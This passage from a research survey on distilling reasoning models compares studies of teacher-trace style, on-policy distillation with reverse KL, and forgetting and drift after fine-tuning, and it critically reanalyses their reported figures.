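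Across the 11 teachers, the ratio's correlation with student accuracy averaged 0.86 in absolute value over five students, compared with 0.49 for average surprisal. Lowering the cap on the rank from 100 to 50 reduces the correlation to 0.70, so the formula may be partly tuned to these data. A quality score based on word frequencies, which does not depend on the student, reached 0.65. That was higher than for every student-specific measure except the ratio, so part of what makes a trace useful seems to be the same for all students.

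Yang and colleagues also used the ratio to choose one of 33 candidate traces for each problem. Qwen3-14B scored 70.2% when trained on randomly chosen traces, 73.4% on the most probable traces and 78.6% on the traces with the lowest ratios. Training on the best single teacher's traces had given 77.4%, so the method's main benefit is avoiding the need to train a student on every teacher's traces to find the best one.

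Other measures assess what the student can do with a trace. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) gives the student part of a correct solution and counts how often the student can finish it. *LARK* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) selects traces on which the student's training loss falls quickly, and reports better results than with other selection methods.

### Keeping the questions and changing the writer

The correlations cannot show that unfamiliar writing causes the harm, because teachers differ in many other ways. Several experiments give stronger evidence by keeping the questions fixed.

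*Hint Tuning* shortens a reasoning model's traces to what an instruct model needs to reach the answer, then trains the reasoning model on the result. Before training, the model scored 73.3% on AIME 2025 and 40.0% on HMMT. After training on 1,000 of its own traces, it scored 50.0% and 53.3%. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, it scored 43.3% and 26.7%. Both kinds of trace lowered the AIME score considerably.

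These figures are unreliable because they seem to come from a single attempt at each problem. Each test has 30 problems, and every score is a multiple of one thirtieth. The student appears to be Qwen3-4B-Thinking, judging by the untrained scores and output lengths. In the main results, which average 16 attempts, the same method gave that model 59.4% on AIME and only 32.7% on HMMT, so the 53.3% was probably lucky.

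The main results contain a better test of familiarity. Training on 1,000 full DeepSeek-R1 traces raised the average mathematics scores of three students that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1. The 7B rose from 40.7% to 43.4%, the 14B from 48.3% to 51.8%, and the 32B from 51.6% to 57.2%. The same training lowered Qwen3-4B-Thinking from 59.3% to 51.4%. Familiarity would explain the difference, although the Qwen model also started with the highest score, so its score had the most room to decline.

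Shmidman, Fredman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason*, found no such penalty. They collected 242,000 mathematics problems that both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B had solved, then took two 12-billion-parameter base models and trained a separate version of each on each teacher's traces. One of the base models, Nemotron Nano, had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1 traces. Its loss on DeepSeek-R1's traces was low from the start, while its loss on GPT-OSS's traces started much higher and gradually fell. Yet both versions of Nemotron Nano solved 83.3% of AIME 2025, and they differed by at most one point on GSM8K and MATH-500.

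A problem counted as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded, which can hide differences in how often a single attempt succeeds. The students also trained on about 11.5 billion tokens, probably enough to learn an unfamiliar style, whereas Yang and colleagues used 5,000 traces. The experiment has no score for the students before this training, so it shows that the two teachers were about equally good for these students, but not how much either helped. GPT-OSS's traces had one clear advantage: students trained on them wrote only about a quarter as many tokens as those trained on the other teacher's traces.

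### Letting the student veto unlikely tokens

Kim, Seo and Lee (2025), in *In Their Own Words*, changed the traces token by token. In their method, reverse speculative decoding, a teacher proposes each token, and the token is kept if the student gives it a probability of at least 1%. Otherwise the student samples a replacement, and the teacher continues from there. The student was Qwen3-0.6B, and the teacher was a 7B model that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces.

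| Training traces | Problems solved | Tokens below 1% probability | GPQA-Diamond | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 24.8 | 25.95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,000 | 6.70% | 12.9 | 20.64 |
| 7B teacher | 234 | 2.98% | 12.3 | 20.34 |
| Student alone | 122 | 0.00% | 22.0 | 25.80 |
| Teacher with student veto | 180 | 0.09% | 26.8 | 27.21 |

The student lost 5.3 points when it trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces and gained 1.3 with the veto. Replacements made up only 0.64% of the tokens.

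The two training sets also differ in size. One has 1,000 full traces, while the other has 180, plus the first 128 tokens of the failed attempts. The 7B teacher's row is a fairer comparison, with 234 full traces and almost the same loss.

More than half of the loss with DeepSeek-R1's traces comes from GPQA-Diamond. The student scored 12.9% on it, while guessing would score 25%, so many of its outputs must have contained no valid answer. Without GPQA-Diamond, the average still falls by 3.1 points, compared with 5.3 when it is included. So the mismatch seems to have damaged both the student's reasoning and its ability to finish its answers.

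Kim and colleagues conclude that such traces suit only the student that helped write them. Traces made with the 0.6B student lowered Qwen3-1.7B's score from 39.3% to 34.8%, while traces made with the 1.7B model raised it to 41.8%. The one exception was Phi-4-Mini, which rose from 18.7% to 21.5% on the 0.6B student's traces. Repeating the procedure three times on the same student lowered its performance.

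### Separating style from substance

If the teacher's ideas help the student but its style does harm, separating the two should improve results. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this for programming in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, with GPT-OSS-120B as the teacher and Qwen3-8B as the student. The two models took turns writing each trace, in spans of up to 20 tokens. The student wrote the stylistic parts, such as "wait" or "but", and the final answer, while the teacher wrote the substance, such as code or numbers. Small classifiers cut each span where it changed from style to substance.

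All the versions below used the same 80,000 programming questions. The scores are percentages on two programming benchmarks.

| Who wrote the training text | LiveCodeBench-V5 | OJBench |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.1 | 18.8 |
| Teacher | 41.3 | 8.7 |
| Teacher reasons, student answers | 47.9 | 12.5 |
| Student reasons, teacher answers | 35.3 | 14.0 |
| Student, best of five attempts | 54.6 | 18.3 |
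| Student, after seeing the teacher's answer | 51.5 | 14.2 |
| Both, taking turns | 62.9 | 25.4 |

Only the student trained on the jointly written traces outscored the untrained model on both tests. The teacher wrote about 78% of the tokens in those traces, so the amount of teacher text alone cannot explain the damage. The worst result on LiveCodeBench came from letting the teacher write only the final answer, perhaps because the style changes abruptly after the student's reasoning.

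Joint traces beat teacher-only traces by 1.1 points with a teacher from the student's own family, 3.5 with DeepSeek-R1 and about 17 with GPT-OSS. This pattern supports the style explanation, but the joint traces may also have been better solutions. With a limit of 40,000 tokens, GPT-OSS and the student together scored 11 points higher on OJBench than GPT-OSS alone, which overtook the pair only when allowed 64,000. Huang and colleagues did not filter out wrong solutions, so some of the student's gain may come from training on more traces that finish and reach a correct program.

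### The same answers with different reasoning

In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) kept a teacher's answers but replaced its reasoning. Wang trained a generator on traces from Qwen3.8-Max to write reasoning that could have led to a given answer. A second model, the critic, then chose the most genuine-looking of several candidates. The student was Qwen3.5-9B-Base, from the same family as Qwen3.8-Max. Each version of the student trained on 5,000 examples with the same prompts, taken from coding sessions.

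| Source of the reasoning | Source of the answers | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Fable 5 | 64.63 | 52.38 |
| Qwen-style generator | Fable 5 | 68.29 | 59.52 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.8-Max | 46.95 | 24.60 |
| TraceInversion | GPT-6.1-SOL | 3.66 | 6.61 |
| Qwen-style generator | GPT-6.1-SOL | 59.15 | 60.05 |

TraceInversion is an earlier method for inventing reasoning to fit an answer. The student trained on TraceInversion's traces and the same GPT-6.1-SOL answers scored 55 points lower on HumanEval+, a set of 164 programming problems.

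Much of that gap probably reflects outputs that contained no usable code. Wang found that the TraceInversion student increasingly fell into loops, and its score fell from 21.95% partway through training to 3.66%. The successful student also scored only 0.61%, or one problem, after 300 training steps. Two other students trained from the same starting model had passed 50% by then, so this one is unlikely to have forgotten how to program and then relearned it. Wang does not report the untrained model's score, the token limit, or how many outputs contained readable code. We therefore cannot tell how much of the 55-point gap comes from worse programming and how much from failures of format or length, or whether the successful student's 59.15% is an improvement on the untrained model.

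Comparing the two students trained on Fable 5's answers is more informative. Replacing Fable 5's own reasoning added 3.7 points on HumanEval+ and 7.1 on MBPP+. But the student trained on the original reasoning was unstable, and its score fell from 66.46% to 33.54% and recovered to 64.63% during a single run. The gaps shrink to about two points on both tests when we compare each student's best checkpoint.

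Matching the student's style is evidently not enough on its own. Qwen3.8-Max's own traces are real examples of the style that the generator imitates, yet they produced a much weaker student than Fable 5's did. The two sets also differ in their answers, and Wang attributes the result to Qwen3.8-Max being a weaker teacher.

The generator also had the answer before it wrote the trace, which did considerable harm in Lee and colleagues' experiments. This may have done less harm here because the generator was trained to reproduce real traces, whereas their model was instructed to reason towards a known answer.

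### Training on the student's own text

On-policy distillation avoids the mismatch in the text by having the student write all of it. The student first answers a training question. The teacher then computes its own next-token probabilities at every position in that answer. An update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, and the updated student writes new answers.

The usual loss is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a student $P_\theta$, a teacher $P_T$ and a student-written output $y$, it is

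$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\sum_{v} P_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{P_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{P_T(v \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $v$ runs over all possible next tokens. The divergence is "reverse" because the student's probabilities do the weighting. In the forward version, the two distributions swap places.

*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) uses a cheaper estimate that looks only at the token the student actually wrote. Each token receives the score

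$$A_t = -\text{clip}\big(\log P_\theta(y_t) - \log P_T(y_t),\, -1,\, 1\big),$$

with both probabilities conditioned on the question and the earlier tokens. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.9, the score is +0.59 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the score reaches the lower limit of −1 and training makes it less likely. No one needs to check whether the final answer is right.

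### Small students that do not stop

*Solving Without Stopping* distilled Qwen3-8B into three smaller Qwen3 models, with and without a separate reasoning phase. For the results below, the reasoning students first learned the format from about 5,900 short solutions. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks and the share of all reasoning outputs that hit the token limit.

| Student | Accuracy without reasoning phase | Accuracy with reasoning phase | Reasoning outputs cut off |
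|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 42.7 → 54.9 | 53.2 → 65.1 | 27% → 28% |
| 1.7B | 29.4 → 44.0 | 35.8 → 39.2 | 39% → 54% |
| 0.6B | 4.8 → 32.8 | 23.8 → 29.4 | 39% → 63% |

Average accuracy rose for every student, although long teacher traces often make small students less accurate. But an output counted as correct if the student marked the right answer anywhere in it, even if the output never finished. The table therefore overstates how often the smaller reasoning students give a finished reply with the right answer.

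The teacher's feedback explains why the students kept writing. Where a student ended its reasoning, the teacher usually predicted an ending there too. But in a typical output that ran to the length limit, the teacher never gave ending the reasoning a probability above about one in ten million, so its feedback didn't push the student to stop. Distillation mostly preserved the stops that came with a correct answer. Before training, these made up about 52% of the 4B student's stops but 4% of the 0.6B student's, so after distillation the smallest student almost never ended its reasoning.

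The gains were also limited. In all 27 combinations of student, training route and benchmark, the distilled student's accuracy on one attempt stayed below the share of problems the student could solve at least once in 32 or 48 attempts before distillation. Most of the improvement came from solving those problems more reliably.

Other reasoning students learned the format from 1,524 of the teacher's own long solutions. After this fine-tuning, their average accuracies were 33.0%, 12.8% and 5.5%, from the largest student to the smallest. On-policy distillation then raised these to 64.9%, 39.4% and 26.2%, although the two smaller students never finished an answer in testing. The on-policy stage used about 13,600 problems, but no students trained on teacher traces for all of them. The experiment therefore shows that on-policy distillation can help small students, but not how much harm it avoids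 compared with training on traces.

The choice of teacher still matters in on-policy training. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the teacher with the highest score was the least effective. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with two teachers. The better student came from the teacher that scored lower on benchmarks but had more overlap with the student in likely next tokens. Although the student writes the text, a teacher that writes differently may still give poor guidance on how to continue it.

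### New skills and new facts

Reverse KL also limits what the student can learn. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, separated facts from skills using artificial arithmetic. Each "fact" was a random table that mapped two digits to a third, so a model could only memorise it. The skill was combining results from separate branches of a calculation. The student had learned only to work along a single chain. The teachers were copies of the student with extra training on new tables, branching calculations, or both.

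On average across four models, students of the skilled teacher solved 79.1% of branching problems with unseen structures, while control students, whose teacher had no extra training, solved 0.7%. Students of the teacher with new facts answered only 13.1% of single questions about those facts and 0.5% of chains that used them.

The weighting in the loss explains the difference. Let $p$ be the student's probability for a token and $q$ the teacher's. The gradient with respect to the token's raw score is $p\,(\log (p/q) - \text{KL})$ for reverse KL, where KL is the divergence at that position, and $p - q$ for forward KL. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the student gives the correct one a probability of 0.001 while the teacher gives it 0.99. The gradient is about −0.011 with reverse KL and −0.989 with forward KL. Reverse KL therefore pushes the student towards the correct token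 about 86 times more weakly, so a student that is confidently wrong about a fact barely learns the right answer.

Switching to forward KL raised recall of the new facts from 11% to 54% for Qwen3-4B and from 33% to 94% for Gemma 2 2B. Recall was almost the same whether the student or the teacher had written the text. For the branching skill, student-written text gave higher accuracy in three of four comparisons. This is direct evidence for on-policy training, but only on an artificial task and with teachers closely related to their students. With Qwen3-4B, a loss that mixes the two divergences did best on both abilities, at 64% on facts and 86% on branching problems.

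Tang and Yang found the same division with real questions. They trained one teacher on 809 facts from 2026 until it correctly answered 84.6% of the questions about them. After reverse-KL distillation on those questions, a Qwen3-4B student scored 9.6%, slightly below its original 11.3%. Distillation from a mathematics teacher raised the student's score on 201 competition problems from 17.4% to 23.9%, a gain of 13 problems.

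## What fine-tuning does to a model that can already reason

Training on another model's text can teach a student new skills, but it can also damage skills the student already had. Suppose training fixes a share $g$ of the questions that a student used to get wrong and breaks a share $f$ of those it used to get right. If the student's original accuracy is $q$, its accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = g\,(1-q) - f\,q,$$

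which is positive only when $q < g/(f+g)$. With invented values of 0.3 for $g$ and 0.1 for $f$, the break-even point is 75%. The same training then adds 22 points to a student that starts at 20% and takes 6 points from one that starts at 90%.

A base model usually scores low before fine-tuning, partly because it has not learned to finish an answer in the expected form, so training on most worked solutions helps. An instruct model may already solve most of the questions, as many of Kajitsuka and colleagues' student models did in mathematics. A reasoning model can also lose its trained habit of writing a trace before it answers.

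### Forgetting and drift

Forgetting is the loss of an ability that a model had before it trained on something else. Drift is how much training changes the model, either in its parameters (parameter drift) or in the probabilities it gives to possible answers (output drift).

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for the kind of drift that best predicts forgetting. Their measure is the forward KL divergence, here between the starting model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi_\theta$ on questions $x$ from the new task:

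$$D = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\right]$$

In a hypothetical example, a model can solve a problem correctly in two ways, which it uses with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. If training shifts these to 0.8 and 0.2, $D$ is 0.04. If training on someone else's solutions reverses them to 0.1 and 0.9, $D$ is 1.76, although the model is no more accurate.

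The first test of output drift used a small network that learned to recognise clothing and then to sort handwritten digits into odd and even. Output drift accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, compared with 34% to 58% for three measures of parameter drift. In language models, output drift accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, or about 27% of the variation.

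Shenfeld and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. Reinforcement learning left its scores on unrelated tests nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new tasks but caused much more forgetting. The difference came from whether the model generated its own training text. On the chemistry questions, methods that trained on the model's own outputs caused less drift from the original model, whether or not they penalised wrong answers. In the digit task, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers chose the correct labels closest to what the network already tended to output.

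### When the training data leaves the reasoning out

Fine-tuning can damage a model's reasoning even when the training data contains no reasoning. In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on answers alone for MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and for a set of commonsense questions. For GSM8K they included the worked steps. When they prompted the fine-tuned models to reason, all three did worse on GSM8K than before fine-tuning, and the losses tended to be larger for Llama, the smallest model. After training on the commonsense questions, Llama responded to a question about a painful eye by writing nearly the same sentence ten times.

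The researchers also cut the reasoning short to see whether the answer changed. After training on the commonsense questions or on MedQA, Llama kept its answer more often, which they interpret as a loss of faithfulness. But a model that has learned to answer such questions directly would also keep its answer, because it no longer needs the steps. The learning rate for MedQA was also 20 times the rate for GSM8K, which makes it hard to compare the effects of the datasets.

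A fall in accuracy can mean that a model reasons worse or that it has stopped writing its reasoning. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) measured these two effects separately in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*. They used LoRA to fine-tune four reasoning models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 2,674 chemistry questions. The training responses contained an explanation and an answer, but no separate reasoning trace.

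Ordinary fine-tuning used each model's default format for a missing reasoning trace, which is an empty trace for Qwen3-8B and no trace for the other three models. The first remedy, masking, put an empty trace in every example but excluded it from the loss, so that the model did not learn to write empty traces. The second remedy added short traces to 90% of the examples, which GPT-5-mini wrote after being given the answers.

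The table gives percent accuracy, with the share of outputs containing a complete, non-empty trace in parentheses.

| Model and test | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Masking | Teacher traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 28.9 (73) | 54.1 (0) | 42.8 (81) | 50.8 (99) |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 95.3 (98) | 79.5 (60) | 96.5 (100) | 96.7 (100) |
| Nemotron-7B, chemistry | 34.0 (73) | 53.5 (0) | 44.3 (75) | 44.7 (98) |
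| Nemotron-7B, GSM8K | 94.5 (100) | 92.4 (99) | 94.7 (100) | 92.8 (100) |
| Llama-R1-8B, chemistry | 32.4 (57) | 54.5 (0) | 41.8 (62) | 55.3 (98) |
| Llama-R1-8B, GSM8K | 85.9 (94) | 69.9 (59) | 71.7 (100) | 68.4 (100) |
| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | 23.8 (84) | 19.9 (59) | 20.7 (62) | 10.9 (24) |
| Olmo-3-7B, GSM8K | 96.5 (100) | 41.4 (45) | 64.8 (69) | 21.1 (22) |

On chemistry, three of the four models almost entirely stopped writing traces, yet became much more accurate. Part of the gain came from finishing more answers, because 27% of Qwen3-8B's outputs broke off mid-trace before training. But even when Qwen3-8B had completed its trace, it was right only 39.6% of the time. The models may also still have been reasoning in writing after training, because the training responses taught them to explain the answer in the reply itself.

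The harm showed up on GSM8K, which was not part of the training. Qwen3-8B lost 16 points, although 98% of its remaining valid traces led to the right answer. Twist and colleagues conclude that a model can become less likely to reason without reasoning any worse when it does.

Qwen3-8B, though, probably lost points because some of its outputs were unfinished, not because it skipped the trace. About 18% of its GSM8K outputs broke off mid-trace, and 22% had an empty trace. If all the outputs that broke off were wrong, those with an empty trace must have been right about 93% of the time, and unfinished outputs would account for nearly the whole loss.

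Unfinished outputs also explain most of Olmo's drop in accuracy on GSM8K. Few of them reached the token limit; the model usually ended its output before closing the reasoning trace. Fine-tuning on teacher traces made this worse even though all of those traces had proper endings, and Twist and colleagues could not establish why.

Llama's GSM8K results are the clearest evidence that traces alone are not enough. After ordinary fine-tuning, only 59% of its outputs contained a valid trace. After training on teacher traces, all of them did, but its accuracy was no better, so its reasoning had evidently got worse.

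Masking protected GSM8K accuracy for Qwen and Nemotron, but both learned less chemistry than with ordinary fine-tuning. Each chemistry score has a margin of error of about 7 points. For Qwen3-8B, a simpler change worked at least as well as masking. Twist and colleagues left the trace out of the training data instead of including an empty one, and the model scored 96.3% on GSM8K and 52.3% on chemistry. For Olmo, doing the opposite and including an empty trace raised the GSM8K score from 41.4% to 74.8%.

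### Mathematics training and other abilities

Data with full reasoning traces can also cause forgetting. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 mathematics problems. Two were students trained to imitate correct solutions from a 32B Qwen model, one using solutions generated with the larger model's reasoning mode on and the other using solutions generated with it off. The third was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers. The averages below are calculated from the individual test scores, because the paper's printed average of 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning tasks does not match them.

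| Test | Before training | Long traces | Short solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, four tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, four tests | 30.2 | 45.3 | 44.1 | 51.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented content) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

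The IFEval score before training shows that a recent base model can already have considerable ability to follow instructions, which fine-tuning can reduce. The student trained on short solutions lost as much of this ability as the one trained on long traces, so long reasoning cannot be the only cause. The HaluEval scores are so far below chance that the scoring program probably couldn't read many of the answers.

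Supervised training also caused more output drift than reinforcement learning did. On IFEval prompts, the drift was 0.283 for the short-solution student and 0.019 for the reinforcement-learning student. When asked to write a resignation email, the long-trace student produced many words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" that the base model would not have ranked first. But the learning rate for supervised training was 50 times the rate for reinforcement learning, so the methods alone may not explain the difference in drift.

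Huan and colleagues found the same contrast in a survey of more than 20 published models. But the starting models also differed. In the main comparison, seven of the nine supervised models were trained from instruct models, while all five reinforcement-learning models were trained from base models, which generally have less to forget.

Longer training can reverse some of these losses. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained the same base model on about 20,000 correct traces from a similar teacher. The model's IFEval score had fallen after one pass through the data, as it did for Huan and colleagues, but was above its original level after eight. Huan and colleagues trained for only 1.5 passes, so they may have tested their supervised students during a temporary dip like the one Luo and colleagues saw.

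Ren and colleagues also trained the model on the same questions using either the teacher's solutions with the reasoning removed or solutions written by people. The table shows scores after eight passes through the training data.

| Training solutions | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 77.8 | 37.5 | 64.2 | 54.7 |
| Teacher, with long traces | 95.1 | 55.1 | 68.9 | 72.8 |
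| Teacher, traces removed | 82.4 | 40.3 | 71.7 | 70.9 |
| Human | 74.8 | 20.4 | 52.8 | 62.7 |

The recovery did not extend to every model. A 1.7B student gained little or lost accuracy on every test, and InternLM2.5, a 20B model from another family, finished 4 points below its original IFEval score. Models trained on the long traces also complied with harmful requests more often, though the increase was much smaller when the traces were removed. Their reasoning often included justifications for complying, such as "for educational purposes".

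Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) beat reinforcement learning on all five of Ren and colleagues' reasoning tests when both methods used the same questions and number of updates, although they did not use equal compute. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that SFT can match or beat reinforcement learning when the training prompts vary and the solutions include reasoning. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always have the advantage it had in Huan and colleagues' experiment.

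### Human-like effort is not accuracy

Distillation can also change a model in ways that accuracy does not measure. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether models write more on problems that take people longer. The correlation between output length and human reaction time averaged 0.34 for six models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and 0.53 for comparable instruct models.

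Hu and colleagues call this "negative transfer", but the distilled models were more accurate on average, at 90.0% compared with 85.7%. The correlation measures how a model's effort varies across problems, not its accuracy. The distilled models also did not always start from the instruct models. Huan and colleagues list a base model as the starting point of the 7B Qwen student.

### Drift, unfamiliar style or weaker data

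Drift fits many of these results. Kajitsuka and colleagues' students lost less with fewer updates, and Twist and colleagues' models generally kept their traces longer at lower learning rates. But eight passes through Ren and colleagues' data almost certainly moved the model further than one pass did, yet its IFEval score recovered, so the direction of the change must matter as well as the distance.

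Unfamiliar style is one possible cause of drift, but it cannot explain every drop in performance. Lee and colleagues' student got much worse at mathematics after training on answer-conditioned traces it had written itself. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reports that students reached a lower training loss on DeepSeek-R1's traces than on GPT-OSS-120B's, but then did worse on reasoning tests. Removing traces that often branched into new approaches raised the average score by 3.6 points, so the content of the reasoning mattered too.

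A third possibility is that the new solutions are worse than the ones the student originally learned from. Training on Ren and colleagues' human-written solutions, which were often short and sometimes skipped steps, lowered both mathematics and IFEval scores. But because people wrote them, these solutions differed from the teacher's in style as well as quality. Low-quality data also poorly explains why Luo and colleagues' students got worse, since they trained on correct traces from a much stronger model.

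To separate these explanations, researchers would start with one instruct model that already solves much of the task. They would need four sets of traces for the same questions, with sound and flawed solutions each written in both the student's style and the teacher's. All four sets would have the same final answers and similar lengths. The researchers would train a copy of the model on each set, save it at regular intervals, and compare the copies at points where their outputs had drifted equally far from the original model's. They would test each copy on the trained task and on unrelated ones, and count unfinished outputs separately.

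If drift itself causes the loss in performance, all four copies should lose about the same amount at the same level of drift. If style has its own effect, the copies trained on the teacher's style should lose more, and if solution quality has its own effect, the copies trained on flawed solutions should lose more. Repeating the runs from the matching base model would show how much of the loss depends on the starting point.
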